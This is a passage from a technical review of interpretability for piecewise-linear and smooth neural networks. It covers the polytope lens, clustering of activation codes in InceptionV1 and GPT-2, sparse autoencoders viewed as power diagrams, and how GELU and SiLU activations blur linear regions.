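Woods and colleagues aim their method at controllers for autonomous systems. These controllers often have only a few inputs, so short explanations are more plausible for them than for networks that process images. Even so, they call their explanations "arguably not very satisfying" because the conditions are numerous and complicated. They report no experiments and say the method still needs feedback from real users and regulators.

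## Whether activation patterns are meaningful units

A large network has too many regions to examine one at a time, so an explanation based on regions has to group them. Black and colleagues proposed that a feature (something the network represents, such as a cat ear or a date) is a group of nearby polytopes with similar affine maps. They called this view the polytope lens. It keeps the common idea that features are directions, but each direction represents its feature only within certain regions.

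### Why directions might not be enough

Interpretability researchers often start with single neurons, but many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier, responds to dog noses and metal poles. One in GPT2-Medium, a language model, responds to commas in lists, to adjectives such as "small" and "tired", and to some prepositions.

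Many researchers therefore look for feature directions, which are weighted combinations of neurons. On this view, the direction of an activation vector represents its meaning and the length represents its strength. But n neurons have only n perpendicular directions, so a network that represents more than n features has to use overlapping directions, which is called superposition. Activating one feature then also partly activates others, which is called interference.

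ReLU can remove weak interference but let strong interference through. In an example from Black and colleagues, neuron A responds to cat ears, car wheels and clock faces, and neuron B to dog noses, dumbbells and car wheels. A car neuron in the next layer should switch on only when both are active. Suppose it adds their outputs and has a bias of −1.5. If A and B both output 1, its pre-activation is 0.5 and it switches on. If A outputs 1 and B outputs 0, its pre-activation is −0.5 and it stays off. But if a very clear cat ear makes A output 2 while B outputs 0, the pre-activation is 0.5 again, and the car neuron switches on with no car in the picture.

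In a ReLU network, an activation vector's effect on later layers depends on its length as well as its direction. Doubling the vector in a linear network without biases doubles every class score, so their order stays the same. In a ReLU network, doubling it can switch neurons on or off and change the direction of later activations. When Black and colleagues scaled up the hidden activations for a photo of a cougar, an image classifier's prediction changed to cheetah.

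The exclusive-or network behaves the same way. Suppose again that it answers "yes" when its output is above ½. The output is 1 for the input (0, 1) but 0 for (0, 2), and in general the direction (0, 1) means "yes" only for inputs t·(0, 1) with t between ½ and 3/2. Treating features as directions requires such a range for each direction but provides no way to find it. Black and colleagues hoped that polytope boundaries would supply these ranges.

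### Hamming distance as a stand-in

A spline code can cover any run of consecutive layers. It identifies a polytope in the input space of the first of those layers and records which neurons in the layers are active for inputs in that polytope. The Hamming distance between two codes is the number of entries in which they differ.

Black and colleagues use the Hamming distance between activation codes as a stand-in for the difference between two affine maps. Neighbouring polytopes normally differ in whether one neuron is active, so their maps should be similar unless that neuron has unusually large weights. They mention in a footnote that the maps could be compared directly by measuring the size of the difference between the two matrices, but their experiments use only the codes.

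The stand-in works on average if no neuron dominates. Each switch adds or removes a rank-one matrix of size |u||v|, and if these matrices point in unrelated directions, their squared sizes add up. The difference between two maps then grows roughly with the square root of the Hamming distance. But the matrices can also reinforce each other or cancel, and a single one can be large. Both problems occur in the exclusive-or network:

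| Codes | Hamming distance | Difference between the matrices | Size of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 and 10 | 1 | (1, 1) | 1.4 |
| 10 and 11 | 1 | (−2, −2) | 2.8 |
| 00 and 11 | 2 | (−1, −1) | 1.4 |

The bottom and top bands have the largest Hamming distance, but their maps are more alike than those of the middle and top bands, which are neighbours. With only two neurons there is no averaging, so Hamming distance should reflect the similarity of maps better in a large network. How much better has to be measured, since the codes alone don't determine it. For example, a neuron with output weight zero can add to the Hamming distance without changing the output.

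### Clusters of activations and clusters of codes

The first prediction of the polytope lens was that a polysemantic direction runs through several groups of polytopes, each with a single meaning. To find such groups, Black and colleagues used HDBSCAN, an algorithm that clusters densely packed points. They took the activations of all channels at one position in the image from InceptionV1. They took the MLP pre-activations for individual tokens from GPT-2 small, using a random sample of the Pile, a large text collection.

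They found that most clusters in both networks had one meaning. In the image classifier, some clusters contained particular kinds of animal. In the later layers of GPT-2 small, some were for DNA strings or specific emotional states.

They then replaced each pre-activation by 1 or 0 and clustered the resulting codes by Hamming distance. This also gave meaningful groups. One cluster in an early layer contained "http" and "https", and one in a later layer contained different words for the patients in medical trials. Using codes that covered a late layer through the end of the network, they found clusters for references to figures and tables, for decimal points and for spans of time. They were less sure about one cluster and added a question mark to its label, words followed by commas.

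Black and colleagues call this result mildly surprising, because a code discards the size of every pre-activation. But each bit still gives an inequality that the layer's input must satisfy. An MLP in GPT-2 small has 3,072 hidden neurons and reads a 768-dimensional vector, so the code of one layer imposes 3,072 inequalities on 768 numbers. These inequalities confine the vector to a small part of the space, and inputs with similar codes will usually have similar activations.

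Black and colleagues credit the idea of clustering codes to Srivastava and colleagues, who in 2015 clustered the codes at the final layer of a small network trained on MNIST.

These clusters are weak evidence for polytopes in particular. They show that inputs with nearby activations tend to have similar meanings, which one would expect of any network that computes a fairly smooth function. Black and colleagues make this point and note that it is why nearest-neighbour search works. Clustering raw activations requires no knowledge of where the neurons switch, yet it gave the same kind of results as clustering codes. If the boundaries mattered, clusters of codes should have been measurably better than clusters of raw activations, but the experiment didn't compare the two on any score. Black and colleagues judged the clusters by reading examples, didn't report how many had a single meaning, and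 didn't repeat the clustering on an untrained network.

The clusters are also much larger than regions. Balestriero and colleagues found no two images in the same region of an accurate network, so each picture in a cluster of animal pictures probably lies in a different region. GPT-2 uses GELU, so its codes, which record only the sign of each pre-activation, don't correspond to exact polytopes.

### Directions that kept their meaning

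The same experiment also produced evidence for directions. Black and colleagues applied non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) to the activations in layer 4 of GPT-2 small. NMF approximates each activation vector by a sum of non-negative multiples of a few fixed vectors, in this case 64. Separately, they clustered the codes from that layer and labelled each cluster. For each NMF direction, they then checked the labels of the activations closest to it in angle.

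The NMF directions appeared largely monosemantic, although the single neurons still looked highly polysemantic. The same procedure yielded monosemantic directions in InceptionV1. If polytopes were the right units in a strong sense, even a good direction would cross many boundaries and change its meaning with length, so the activations closest to it in angle, which vary in length, would carry several labels. Black and colleagues concluded that some feature directions are coherent across all the polytopes in a layer, because the affine maps in those polytopes are similar enough.

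The check is limited to the activations closest to each direction. Black and colleagues cite a 2021 study of BERT, an earlier language model, which found that the examples that activate a neuron most strongly can make it appear to encode a simple concept when it encodes something more complex. The same could happen with an NMF direction.

A more direct test of the first prediction would be to collect the inputs that activate a polysemantic direction, group them by region, and check whether each group has one meaning. The reported experiments start from clusters of whole activation vectors instead, so they don't show that regions separate the meanings of a polysemantic neuron.

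### Boundary density within and between classes

The second prediction is that boundaries should be denser between inputs with different meanings. One reason is that the network needs thresholds to keep overlapping features apart. Another is that an affine map can't make classes linearly separable if they weren't already, so the network has to fold the data, and each fold needs a boundary.

Black and colleagues tested this on InceptionV1. They first drew a plane through the activations for three photos (a banana, a coffee cup and a projector) in the 40,768-dimensional input space of inception5a, a late layer. They computed the code at each point of a 4,096 × 4,096 grid and mapped the Hamming distance between neighbouring points. The map was densest between the three photos.

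The density of boundaries between two images can be measured by dividing the Hamming distance between their codes by the Euclidean distance between their activation vectors. The division is necessary because images of different classes also have activations that lie further apart, and a longer path crosses more boundaries. In the trained network, the density was lower for pairs from the same class than for pairs from different classes (t = −14.7, p ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁴⁶). The gap widened in layers closer to the output and was absent in an untrained network.

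The tiny p-value is evidence only that the gap isn't zero, and Black and colleagues call the gap small. If the two groups were of equal size, the reported t-statistic and 1,873 degrees of freedom imply that their averages differ by about two thirds of a standard deviation. Many same-class pairs must therefore have a higher density than many different-class pairs.

The exclusive-or network shows how that can happen. The two "yes" corners, (0, 1) and (1, 0), have the same code, so the density between them is 0. The two "no" corners, (0, 0) and (1, 1), differ in both neurons and lie √2 apart, so the density between them is 1.4. Every pair with different answers differs in one neuron at distance 1, for a density of 1. The average is 0.7 within classes and 1 between them, as predicted, but the pair with the highest density has the same answer. The fold between (0, 0) and (1, 1) is necessary because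 the network must give these two distant inputs the same output.

Black and colleagues call this representational convergence, and they call the opposite, where a network separates inputs that start close together, representational divergence. They think a mechanistic description should track both as part of how groups of polytopes carry activations from one layer to the next. But convergence also means that inputs with the same meaning can lie in distant polytopes, so one meaning can need several groups of polytopes, and the distance between their codes won't show that they belong together.

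A second measurement gave a weaker result. Black and colleagues interpolated between the activations of two images and estimated the density around each point along the path, averaging over 200 such paths. In the example they plot, density was highest in the middle, where the predicted class changed most often, but they describe the trend as relatively weak. Density also rose about halfway along the path in lower layers, which they attribute to the path leaving the range of typical activations, so a rise in the middle doesn't have to reflect a change in meaning.

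The comparison with an untrained network is of limited help. Black and colleagues report in their appendix that their untrained network sent all inputs to nearly the same output, perhaps because of its batch normalisation, but they didn't investigate why. If activations from all images merge in the later layers, the lack of a gap between classes there means little. Later, independent work by Humayun and colleagues gives better support for the second prediction. They drew exact regions for small networks and found that the regions were packed around the decision boundary late in training.

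### What happens when activations are scaled

The third prediction was about the range in which a direction is valid. If polytope boundaries mark the ends of that range, the predicted class should tend to change where scaling an activation vector moves it through densely packed boundaries. Black and colleagues scaled the activations for individual images at inception3a, an earlier layer of InceptionV1, and plotted the class scores with the boundary density.

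Black and colleagues found that the density of polytope boundaries peaked about halfway between the origin and the original activation, and fell steadily as they scaled the activation up. But the predicted class changed many times at large scales, where there were few boundaries. They say this didn't match the prediction they drew from the polytope lens, and conclude that boundaries mark only the inner end of the valid range of scales.

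Even the inner end may have little to do with meaning. The peak also appeared when they scaled random noise instead of an image's activations, so a shell of dense boundaries seems to surround the origin in every direction. They suspect, but aren't sure, that the shell is related to the geometry of high-dimensional spheres, whose volume lies mostly near the surface. The peak was absent in the untrained network, but that network's outputs were all nearly the same.

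The mismatch at large scales arises because ReLU networks are piecewise linear. Let a be the activation vector and t the scale. A neuron in the next layer has pre-activation t(w·a) + b, which changes sign at most once as t grows, at t = −b/(w·a). Deeper neurons can switch more often, but the network has finitely many regions, all convex, so the ray ta eventually stays in one region. From then on, every class score is linear in t, and two scores can swap order without any neuron switching. For example, scores of 5 + t and 2 + 2t swap at t = 3.

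The same thing can happen at any scale, because the output still varies within a region. Along the multiples t·(0, 1) in the exclusive-or network, the neurons switch at t = 0 and t = 1, while the answer changes at t = ½ and t = 3/2, so the middle band contains both "yes" and "no" inputs. The rule for computing the score changes at the region's boundaries, and the decision boundary can run anywhere between them.

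### Regions against directions

An advocate of directions can accept that networks are nonlinear and claim only that the directions in each layer's activations have meanings, and that the nonlinearities between layers turn one set of meaningful directions into the next. Circuit analysis then has to explain how they do this. An input could cross thousands of boundaries inside an MLP without making the directions before and after the MLP any less meaningful. The exactness of the polytope description doesn't show that polytopes are meaningful units either, because the description is just as exact for a network with random weights.

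Black and colleagues accept that the polytope lens is compatible with directions that keep their meaning everywhere. Within a single polytope, the polytope and direction views are identical. In a network without biases, they nearly coincide everywhere, because multiplying an input by a positive number never moves it out of its polytope. Black and colleagues also concede that the polytope lens may add relatively little if networks mostly use linear representations.

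The rest of their case is about combinations of features. Suppose we had a complete list of a layer's feature directions. If 10 out of 1,000 features are active at a time, there are about 10²³ possible combinations, each with its own pattern of interference. Predicting which neurons in the next layer switch on would require adding up the interference for that particular combination. The list alone would therefore not be enough to predict what the network does without running it.

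How serious this is depends on how often interference switches neurons on or off and how much effect those neurons have, which none of the three experiments measured. If interference rarely pushes a neuron across its threshold, or if the neurons it does switch have little effect, directions are enough. Black and colleagues note that assumptions about the inputs could make the interference negligible. If interference often switches neurons with a large effect, the meaning of a direction depends on what else is active. One could test this by recording how often each neuron changes state when a feature's neighbours change, and how much the affine map changes when it does.

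The scaling argument is weaker for transformers. Layer normalisation rescales the residual stream to a fixed length before each MLP, so two vectors that differ only in length give the MLP the same input and fall in the same region. But when other features are present, making one feature stronger changes the direction of the whole vector, which can still move it into another region. Suppose the stream is the sum of two perpendicular features, F and G, with equal strength, so that it points 45 degrees away from F. If F becomes three times as strong, the angle falls to about 18 degrees, so the MLP receives a different input and neurons can switch.

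### Clusters, sparse autoencoders and shared directions

Clustering gives each activation a single label, but a passage can be in French, about cooking and phrased as a question all at once. Representing ten independent yes/no properties takes ten directions but 2¹⁰ = 1,024 clusters, one for each combination. Black and colleagues recognise this as a serious weakness, and admit that the polytope lens does not yet break a representation into parts that people can understand separately.

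They also point out that clustering is an extreme case of a more flexible method. Finding N clusters is like finding N directions of which exactly one can be active at a time. The flexible version allows several active directions. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, does this. It is a small network that takes activation vectors x from a larger model, turns each into a long code z with few non-zero entries, and tries to rebuild x from the code:

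$$z = \rho(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Each entry of z is a candidate feature, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is its direction. The function ρ can be ReLU, JumpReLU (which keeps an entry only if it exceeds a threshold), or TopK (which keeps only the K largest entries).

Budd, Ideami and colleagues (2025), in *SplInterp*, apply the spline theory of deep learning to these networks. All three versions of ρ keep some entries unchanged and set the others to zero. Let S be the set of entries that ρ keeps, and let $P_S$ be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for each of them. Then, for all inputs with the same S,

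$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,P_S\,(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}) + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

This is an affine map, and S acts as an activation pattern. An SAE therefore divides activation space into convex regions, one for each set of features that can be active together. With d entries, there are at most $2^d$ such sets for ReLU and JumpReLU, and at most $\binom{d}{K}$ for TopK. Unlike a ReLU network, an SAE with TopK or a non-zero JumpReLU threshold can be discontinuous at the boundaries, because an entry can be well above zero just before it is set to zero.

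For TopK, the regions have a simple geometric form. Let $w_i$ be row i of $W_{\text{enc}}$ and $b_i$ its bias, and give entry i the centre $w_i$ and the constant $|w_i|^2 + 2b_i$. The quantity that defines a power diagram is then

$$|x - w_i|^2 - |w_i|^2 - 2b_i = |x|^2 - 2\,(w_i \cdot x + b_i).$$

The entries with the K largest pre-activations are therefore those whose centres are nearest to x in this adjusted sense. Budd and colleagues prove that the regions form a power diagram of order K, in which each cell contains the inputs that share the same K nearest centres. This is also an ordinary power diagram, where each region's centre is the average of the K rows active there. For a ReLU layer, the centre is the sum of the active rows.

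The k-means clustering method fits into the same framework. It assigns each point to the cluster with the nearest centre and chooses the centres to minimise the sum of squared distances. Budd and colleagues describe it as an autoencoder whose code is a fixed one-hot vector in each region, so all inputs in a region have the same reconstruction, the cluster's centre. A TopK SAE with K = 1 is more flexible because it picks one direction per input and also gives a strength, so the reconstruction can move along a line.

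Budd and colleagues then prove that if an autoencoder could use any affine map in each region, the best one would combine clustering with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. It would replace each point with the average of its region plus a correction along that region's main directions of variation, using more directions in regions where the data vary in more ways. On 100 points in the plane, drawn from three clusters, the TopK SAE had a lower reconstruction error than k-means but a higher one than k-means with one principal direction per cluster. This agrees with the theory, although the example is tiny.

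The dispute over regions and directions therefore involves a tradeoff between accuracy and a common vocabulary. Separate directions for each region describe the activations more accurately, but entry 5 of the code in one region is then unrelated to entry 5 in another. An SAE uses the same list of directions everywhere and has a larger error. Budd and colleagues describe this as giving up accuracy for interpretability, but their theorem covers only the accuracy. It doesn't establish whether a shared direction has the same meaning in every region that uses it, which is the question Black and colleagues raised about directions in general.

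Work cited by Budd and colleagues gives some reason for doubt. Heap and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on transformers with random weights, and the resulting features scored about as well on an automatic measure of interpretability as features from a trained transformer. Features that look meaningful can therefore come from the text and the method, without any learned computation. The GPT-2 small clusters would need the same control before anyone could attribute their meanings to the network's regions.

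SAEs also don't solve the problem that motivated the polytope lens. An SAE's regions depend on its own encoder and needn't line up with the regions of the model it describes. An SAE trained on the residual stream learns which directions reconstruct the stream well, but its objective doesn't include where the next MLP's neurons switch. Black and colleagues suggested looking for a long list of directions in the spline codes instead. Each direction would represent a set of the model's neurons that tend to switch together, possibly across several layers.

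### Regions and Gaussian clusters as concepts

Some recent work uses regions of activation space as concepts without defining those regions by which neurons are active. *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Ma and Wolfinger, 2026) describes two examples, by Zhao and colleagues (2025) and Shafran and colleagues (2026), which model concepts as mixtures of Gaussian distributions and offer this as an alternative to sparse autoencoders. Each concept is then a cloud of activations with a centre and a spread.

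Gaussian clusters are closer to polytopes than they may seem. Suppose that all clouds are round and have the same variance σ², and that cloud i has centre $\mu_i$ and contains a fraction $\pi_i$ of the data. A point x most probably belongs to the cloud for which

$$|x - \mu_i|^2 - 2\sigma^2 \log \pi_i$$

is smallest, which again defines a power diagram with flat boundaries. If the clouds have different shapes, the boundaries curve. In either case, the regions come from the distribution of the data, so they can follow the meanings in the data closely without corresponding to anything that the network's neurons do.

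Ma and Wolfinger object that such a region is only an empirical cluster with no exact geometry. They define a concept as a cell of a power diagram determined by the model's weights, with one cell per token at the unembedding. Each of these cells is labeled with its token from the start, so its meaning doesn't have to be discovered. For earlier layers, they propose Geometric Lens, which finds the region that each hidden vector lies in and reads out a concept from it. They remark that counting regions "does not by itself yield interpretability", and they see their work as a way to attach meanings to regions that earlier theory had only counted.

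Exact geometric patterns, like clusters, need to be compared with what chance would produce. Ma and Wolfinger cite Golechha and colleagues (2025), who re-examined a report that the vectors for related concepts in a language model form regular polytopes and perpendicular directions. These polytopes have concept vectors as their corners and are not activation regions. Golechha and colleagues found that the same structures arise in high-dimensional spaces even for random sets of unrelated words.

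## GELU and SiLU: regions with blurred edges

Every exact description so far needs an activation function made of straight pieces. Many transformers use smooth ones instead. GPT-2, the source of the text clusters in the previous section, uses GELU, and many newer language models use SiLU. The two functions are

$$\mathrm{GELU}(z) = z\,\Phi(z), \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(z) = z\,\sigma(z),$$

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the logistic function. Both Φ and σ rise smoothly from 0 to 1 and equal ½ at z = 0. ReLU has the same form, with a sudden step from 0 to 1 at zero. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*, proposed GELU and found it slightly more accurate than ReLU on images, text and speech. On CIFAR10, for example, the median error was 7.89% with GELU and 8.16% with ReLU.

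GELU and SiLU lie below ReLU everywhere except at zero, and the gap is the same at z and −z. GELU's gap is largest at z = ±0.75, where it is 0.17. SiLU's gap is largest at z = ±1.28, where it is 0.28, and it shrinks much more slowly as |z| grows.

| Distance of z from zero | GELU's gap to ReLU | SiLU's gap to ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.159 | 0.269 |
| 2 | 0.046 | 0.238 |
| 3 | 0.004 | 0.142 |
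| 4 | 0.0001 | 0.072 |
| 6 | below 0.0001 | 0.015 |

ReLU is zero for negative z, so both functions dip below zero there before they climb back towards it.

### Why no linear region remains

The slope of GELU is Φ(z) + zφ(z), where φ is the normal density. It is 0 at z = −0.75, ½ at z = 0 and 1 at z = 0.75. It then rises to 1.13 at z = 1.41 and falls back towards 1. Hendrycks and Gimpel write that GELU "exhibits curvature at all points". The curvature is actually zero at z = ±√2, where the curve starts to bend the other way, but the slope isn't constant on any interval.

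Adding layers doesn't restore the linear regions. GELU and SiLU are analytic, meaning that near any point they equal a power series, and sums and compositions of analytic functions are also analytic. If an analytic function is affine on even a tiny ball, it is affine everywhere. A GELU or SiLU network therefore either computes one affine function on its whole input space or has no linear regions.

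Activation patterns still exist, because every pre-activation has a sign. In the first layer, the boundaries between patterns are still hyperplanes. But a second-layer pre-activation is now a curved function of the input, so its boundary is curved too, and the inputs that share a pattern need not form a convex set.

### From a choice of piece to a probability

A ReLU neuron chooses the larger of two affine functions, 0 and z = w·x + b, and the spline code records the choice. Balestriero and Baraniuk (2018), in *From Hard to Soft*, replaced the choice with probabilities. They treat each neuron as if it had to guess how its input arose. One of the pieces was picked at random, and the input x is that piece's slope vector $a_r$ plus standard normal noise. The probability density of x under piece r falls off with

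$$\tfrac12|x - a_r|^2 = \tfrac12|x|^2 - a_r \cdot x + \tfrac12|a_r|^2.$$

The first term is the same for all pieces. If the prior probability of piece r is proportional to $\exp(\beta_r + \tfrac12|a_r|^2)$, where $\beta_r$ is the piece's offset, the last term cancels as well. Bayes' rule then gives

$$p_r = \frac{\exp(a_r \cdot x + \beta_r)}{\sum_j \exp(a_j \cdot x + \beta_j)}.$$

The most probable piece is the one with the largest value, which is the one ReLU outputs. For the two pieces of a ReLU neuron, 0 and z, the probability of "on" is eᶻ/(1 + eᶻ) = σ(z). Averaging the pieces, weighted by these probabilities, gives (1 − σ(z))·0 + σ(z)·z, which is SiLU.

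In the exclusive-or network, h₂ has weights (1, 1) and bias −1, so its two pieces have equal prior probabilities. At the corner (0, 0) its pre-activation is −1 and its probability of being on is σ(−1) = 0.27. ReLU rounds this probability down to 0 and outputs 0, whereas SiLU outputs −0.27. The soft code also reflects how close the input is to the boundary. Pre-activations of 0.1 and 5 both have the hard code 1, but their soft codes are 0.52 and 0.99.

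Balestriero and Baraniuk also found a family of functions that runs from a straight line through SiLU to ReLU. The probability σ(z) is the value of p that maximises p·z + H(p), where H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) is the entropy, which is largest when p = ½. Without the entropy, the best p would be 0 or 1, as in the hard code. Now weight the two terms by λ and 1 − λ:

$$\lambda\,p\,z + (1 - \lambda)\,H(p) \quad\text{is largest at}\quad p = \sigma(\eta z), \qquad \eta = \frac{\lambda}{1 - \lambda}.$$

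The neuron then outputs the swish function zσ(ηz), where η sets the sharpness. Swish is SiLU at η = 1, approaches ReLU as η grows, and is the straight line z/2 at η = 0. Since zσ(ηz) = SiLU(ηz)/η, the largest gap to ReLU is 0.28/η.

For a whole layer, a diagonal matrix P of probabilities replaces the matrix D of zeros and ones, and the output is P(Wx + b). Black and colleagues rely on this extension when they suggest that "soft" polytopes could describe GELU networks. In a ReLU network, the matrix DW both produces the output and is the Jacobian, but in a GELU network those two matrices differ. At z = 1, the gate Φ(z) is 0.84 but the slope is 1.08, so a small increase in z raises the output by more than the gate value alone would give. Anyone who wants a linear explanation of one output has to choose between the matrix that reproduces it and the matrix that predicts small changes.

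### GELU as the average of a random gate

Hendrycks and Gimpel arrived at GELU differently. They started with a neuron that multiplies z by a random gate, which is 1 with probability Φ(z) and 0 otherwise. GELU replaces the gate with its average, so the output is zΦ(z). They also trained competitive networks on handwritten digits and on speech with the random gate as the only nonlinearity.

*A Structural Interpretation of GELU and Threshold-Transmission Activations* (Rossi, 2026) describes the gate as a random threshold. The neuron transmits z if z exceeds the threshold and otherwise outputs 0. A standard normal threshold gives GELU, a logistic threshold gives SiLU, and a threshold fixed at zero gives ReLU. SiLU approaches ReLU more slowly than GELU does because the standard logistic distribution has a standard deviation of 1.81, compared with 1 for the standard normal.

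Hendrycks and Gimpel also note that zσ(1.702z), the swish function with sharpness 1.702, closely approximates GELU, so the soft code fits GELU well.

In a network with one hidden layer, the output is a weighted sum of gated pre-activations, so it equals the average of the affine functions for all on/off patterns, weighted by the probability of each pattern. In the exclusive-or network with GELU, at the corner (0, 0), the gate of h₁ is open with probability Φ(0) = 0.5 and the gate of h₂ with probability Φ(−1) = 0.16. The affine functions for the patterns with h₂ off, 0 and s, both equal 0 there, and those for the patterns with h₂ on, 2 − s and 2 − 2s, both equal 2. The average is therefore 2 × 0.16 = 0.32.

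If the two gates open independently, 0.08 of the weight goes to the pattern with h₁ off and h₂ on, which no input can reach in the ReLU network. In Balestriero and Baraniuk's model, neurons are independent when their weight vectors are perpendicular, but these two neurons have the same weights. In deeper networks the average is no longer exact, because the next layer transforms it nonlinearly.

### Exclusive-or with soft edges

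The table shows the output of the exclusive-or network with different activation functions. In the last two rows, the pre-activations are four times as large and the hidden neurons' outputs are divided by four.

| Activation | s = 0 | s = 1 | s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| GELU | 0.32 | 0.84 | 0.27 |
| SiLU | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| GELU, scaled by 4 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| SiLU, scaled by 4 | 0.04 | 0.98 | 0.04 |

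With a threshold of ½, the GELU network still classifies all four corners correctly. The SiLU network misclassifies (0, 0), although a threshold of 0.6 would fix this.

Multiplying a unit's input by 4 and dividing its output by 4 changes nothing in a ReLU network, because ReLU(4z)/4 = ReLU(z). With GELU, the same scaling gives GELU(4z)/4 = zΦ(4z), so the gate rises four times as steeply. The errors at the corners fall below 0.0001. Between the corners, the largest error is about 0.09, near s = 1, where GELU rounds the ReLU network's sharp peak.

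*On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) proves that GELU(λz) is a fixed multiple of GELU(z) only if λ = 1, so GELU has no exact version of ReLU's scaling rule. For standard normal z and large λ, the typical difference between GELU(λz) and λ·GELU(z) is about 0.127λ, which is 18% of the typical size of ReLU(λz). The effect on a whole network can be smaller. *Path-conditioned training* (2026) took a rescaling method for ReLU networks and applied it to GELU networks, which changed the output by about 10% with two layers and about 0.1% with nine.

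As noted earlier, the centres of a ReLU layer's power diagram depend on an arbitrary scale for each neuron. With GELU, this scale is not arbitrary, because the length of a neuron's weight vector determines how sharp its boundary is.

### The transition band

The transition band is the range of pre-activations near zero where a smooth activation is neither almost off nor almost the identity. Its width depends on how large a gap to ReLU is acceptable. For a gap of 0.05, GELU's band runs from about −1.95 to 1.95 and SiLU's from about −4.5 to 4.5. In the input space, the band is a slab on both sides of the neuron's boundary, and its thickness is the band's width divided by the length of the weight vector.

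The two neurons of the exclusive-or network have eight pre-activations across the four corners, and seven of them lie in GELU's band. After scaling by 4, only three remain in the band, and all three are exactly zero, where GELU and ReLU agree.

Whether a trained GELU network behaves like a ReLU network therefore depends on how many of its pre-activations fall in the band. If they followed a standard normal distribution, as Hendrycks and Gimpel roughly assumed when they chose Φ, about 95% would. The standard deviation would have to be about 2.9 for GELU and 6.7 for SiLU for half of them to fall outside.

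Rossi measured the share in small trained models, using an activation function whose band has definite ends. It comes from a threshold that is equally likely to lie anywhere between −a and a:

$$\mathrm{UELU}_a(z) = \begin{cases} 0 & z < -a\\[2pt] \dfrac{z(z + a)}{2a} & -a \le z \le a\\[2pt] z & z > a \end{cases}$$

Rossi either set a = 1.25, which matches GELU's curvature at zero, or learned one value of a for the whole model during training. The table shows the shares of pre-activations on held-out data for the learned values of a.

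| Model and data | Trained a | Below the band | In the band | Above the band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP-Mixer, CIFAR-100 images | 1.25 | 9.4% | 88.6% | 2.0% |
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-100 images | 1.14 | 12.6% | 84.3% | 3.2% |
| GPT, characters of Shakespeare | 0.70 | 10.9% | 87.9% | 1.2% |
| GPT, TinyStories | 1.02 | 25.7% | 73.7% | 0.7% |
| GPT, WikiText-2 | 0.89 | 18.1% | 81.3% | 0.6% |

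Between 74% and 89% of the pre-activations lie in the band, and almost none lie above it. Within the band, UELU is the quadratic function z/2 + z²/(2a), so most pre-activations fall on the curved part of the function. For the polytope picture to hold, most would have to fall on the linear parts. When a neuron's pre-activation rises past zero, its hard code changes from 0 to 1, but its gate only moves from just under ½ to just over ½.

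Training shortened the band in all three language models, but the pre-activations were so close to zero that most still fell inside it. Some units being off does seem to help. With a fixed at 3, between 97% and 99.9% of pre-activations were in the band, and these models did worst on all five tasks. (At a = 3 the function also has a much gentler curve, which could be the reason.)

Smoothing the edge brought only modest gains by itself. GELU beat ReLU on four of the five tasks, including the MLP-Mixer, where accuracy was 50.9% with GELU and 49.2% with ReLU. ReLU did better on Shakespeare. At this scale, someone who needs exact regions could train with ReLU and lose little performance.

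There are good reasons not to apply these percentages to large language models. Rossi recorded them only for models trained with UELU, not GELU or SiLU. The largest of the three language models has six blocks and a 384-dimensional residual stream, and Rossi describes the whole study as deliberately small. The percentages are also averages over all neurons and layers, so some neurons could be nearly always off while others never leave the band.

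*IGLU* (2026) measured a different property of pre-activations, their tail index, which is higher when extreme values are rarer. The index was 20.7 in a trained GPT2-Small and 10.4 in ResNet-20, an image classifier, so extreme pre-activations were rarer in the language model. But multiplying all pre-activations by a constant doesn't change the index, so we can't use it to determine what share of them lies in the band.

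Nobody seems to have published the share of pre-activations that falls in the band for current open language models. According to *Prox* (2026), Qwen3, Llama-3 and Mistral all use SiLU in gated MLPs, which multiply its output by another linear function of the input. SiLU's band is more than twice as wide as GELU's, so it will contain a larger share of pre-activations unless they are also more spread out. Measuring these shares would only require running a model on some text and recording its pre-activations.

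### What survives the smoothing

Binary codes still work as approximate labels, as the text clusters from GPT-2 small showed. Humayun and colleagues used them to map the regions in the last MLP of their GPT-style model approximately, by counting sign changes around each point of a 512 × 512 grid on a plane through the model's token embeddings. Such a map shows where the middles of the transition bands lie but not how wide they are, so it would look the same for a network with sharp switches as for one with gradual changes everywhere.

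Replacing GELU with ReLU in a network with one hidden layer changes the output by at most 0.17 times the sum of the absolute values of the output weights. For the exclusive-or network the sum is 3, so the bound is 0.51, and the error at the corners is at most 0.32. In a layer with thousands of neurons, the bound is usually too loose to be useful because it assumes that every neuron has its maximum error and that no errors cancel.

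The exact results all go:

- A list of linear inequalities no longer determines which formula applies to an input, since every input has its own Jacobian.
- Moving to a nearby input changes the slopes of all neurons a little, instead of switching one neuron and changing the Jacobian by a matrix of rank one.
- The output is no longer a difference of two maximums of finitely many affine functions, so the tropical form and its polytopes don't apply.
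- No finite decision tree with linear models at its leaves can match the network.
- The number of linear regions is one or zero, whatever the network does.

### Counting regions up to a tolerance

We can usefully count a smooth network's regions if we first choose how much error to accept. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Model Complexity of Neural Networks with Curve Activation Functions*, keep a network's weights and replace each neuron's activation with a piecewise-linear function. They choose the pieces separately for each neuron, based on the pre-activations it receives, and use as few as possible while keeping the error within a set limit. The result is an ordinary piecewise-linear network, except that a neuron can have more than two states. They use an upper bound on this network's number of regions to measure the original network's complexity.

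The count must use the fewest pieces possible, because otherwise anyone could raise it by cutting the curve more finely. Hu and colleagues also require the new network to approximate the original function itself, because two networks can agree on every data point and still differ greatly between those points.

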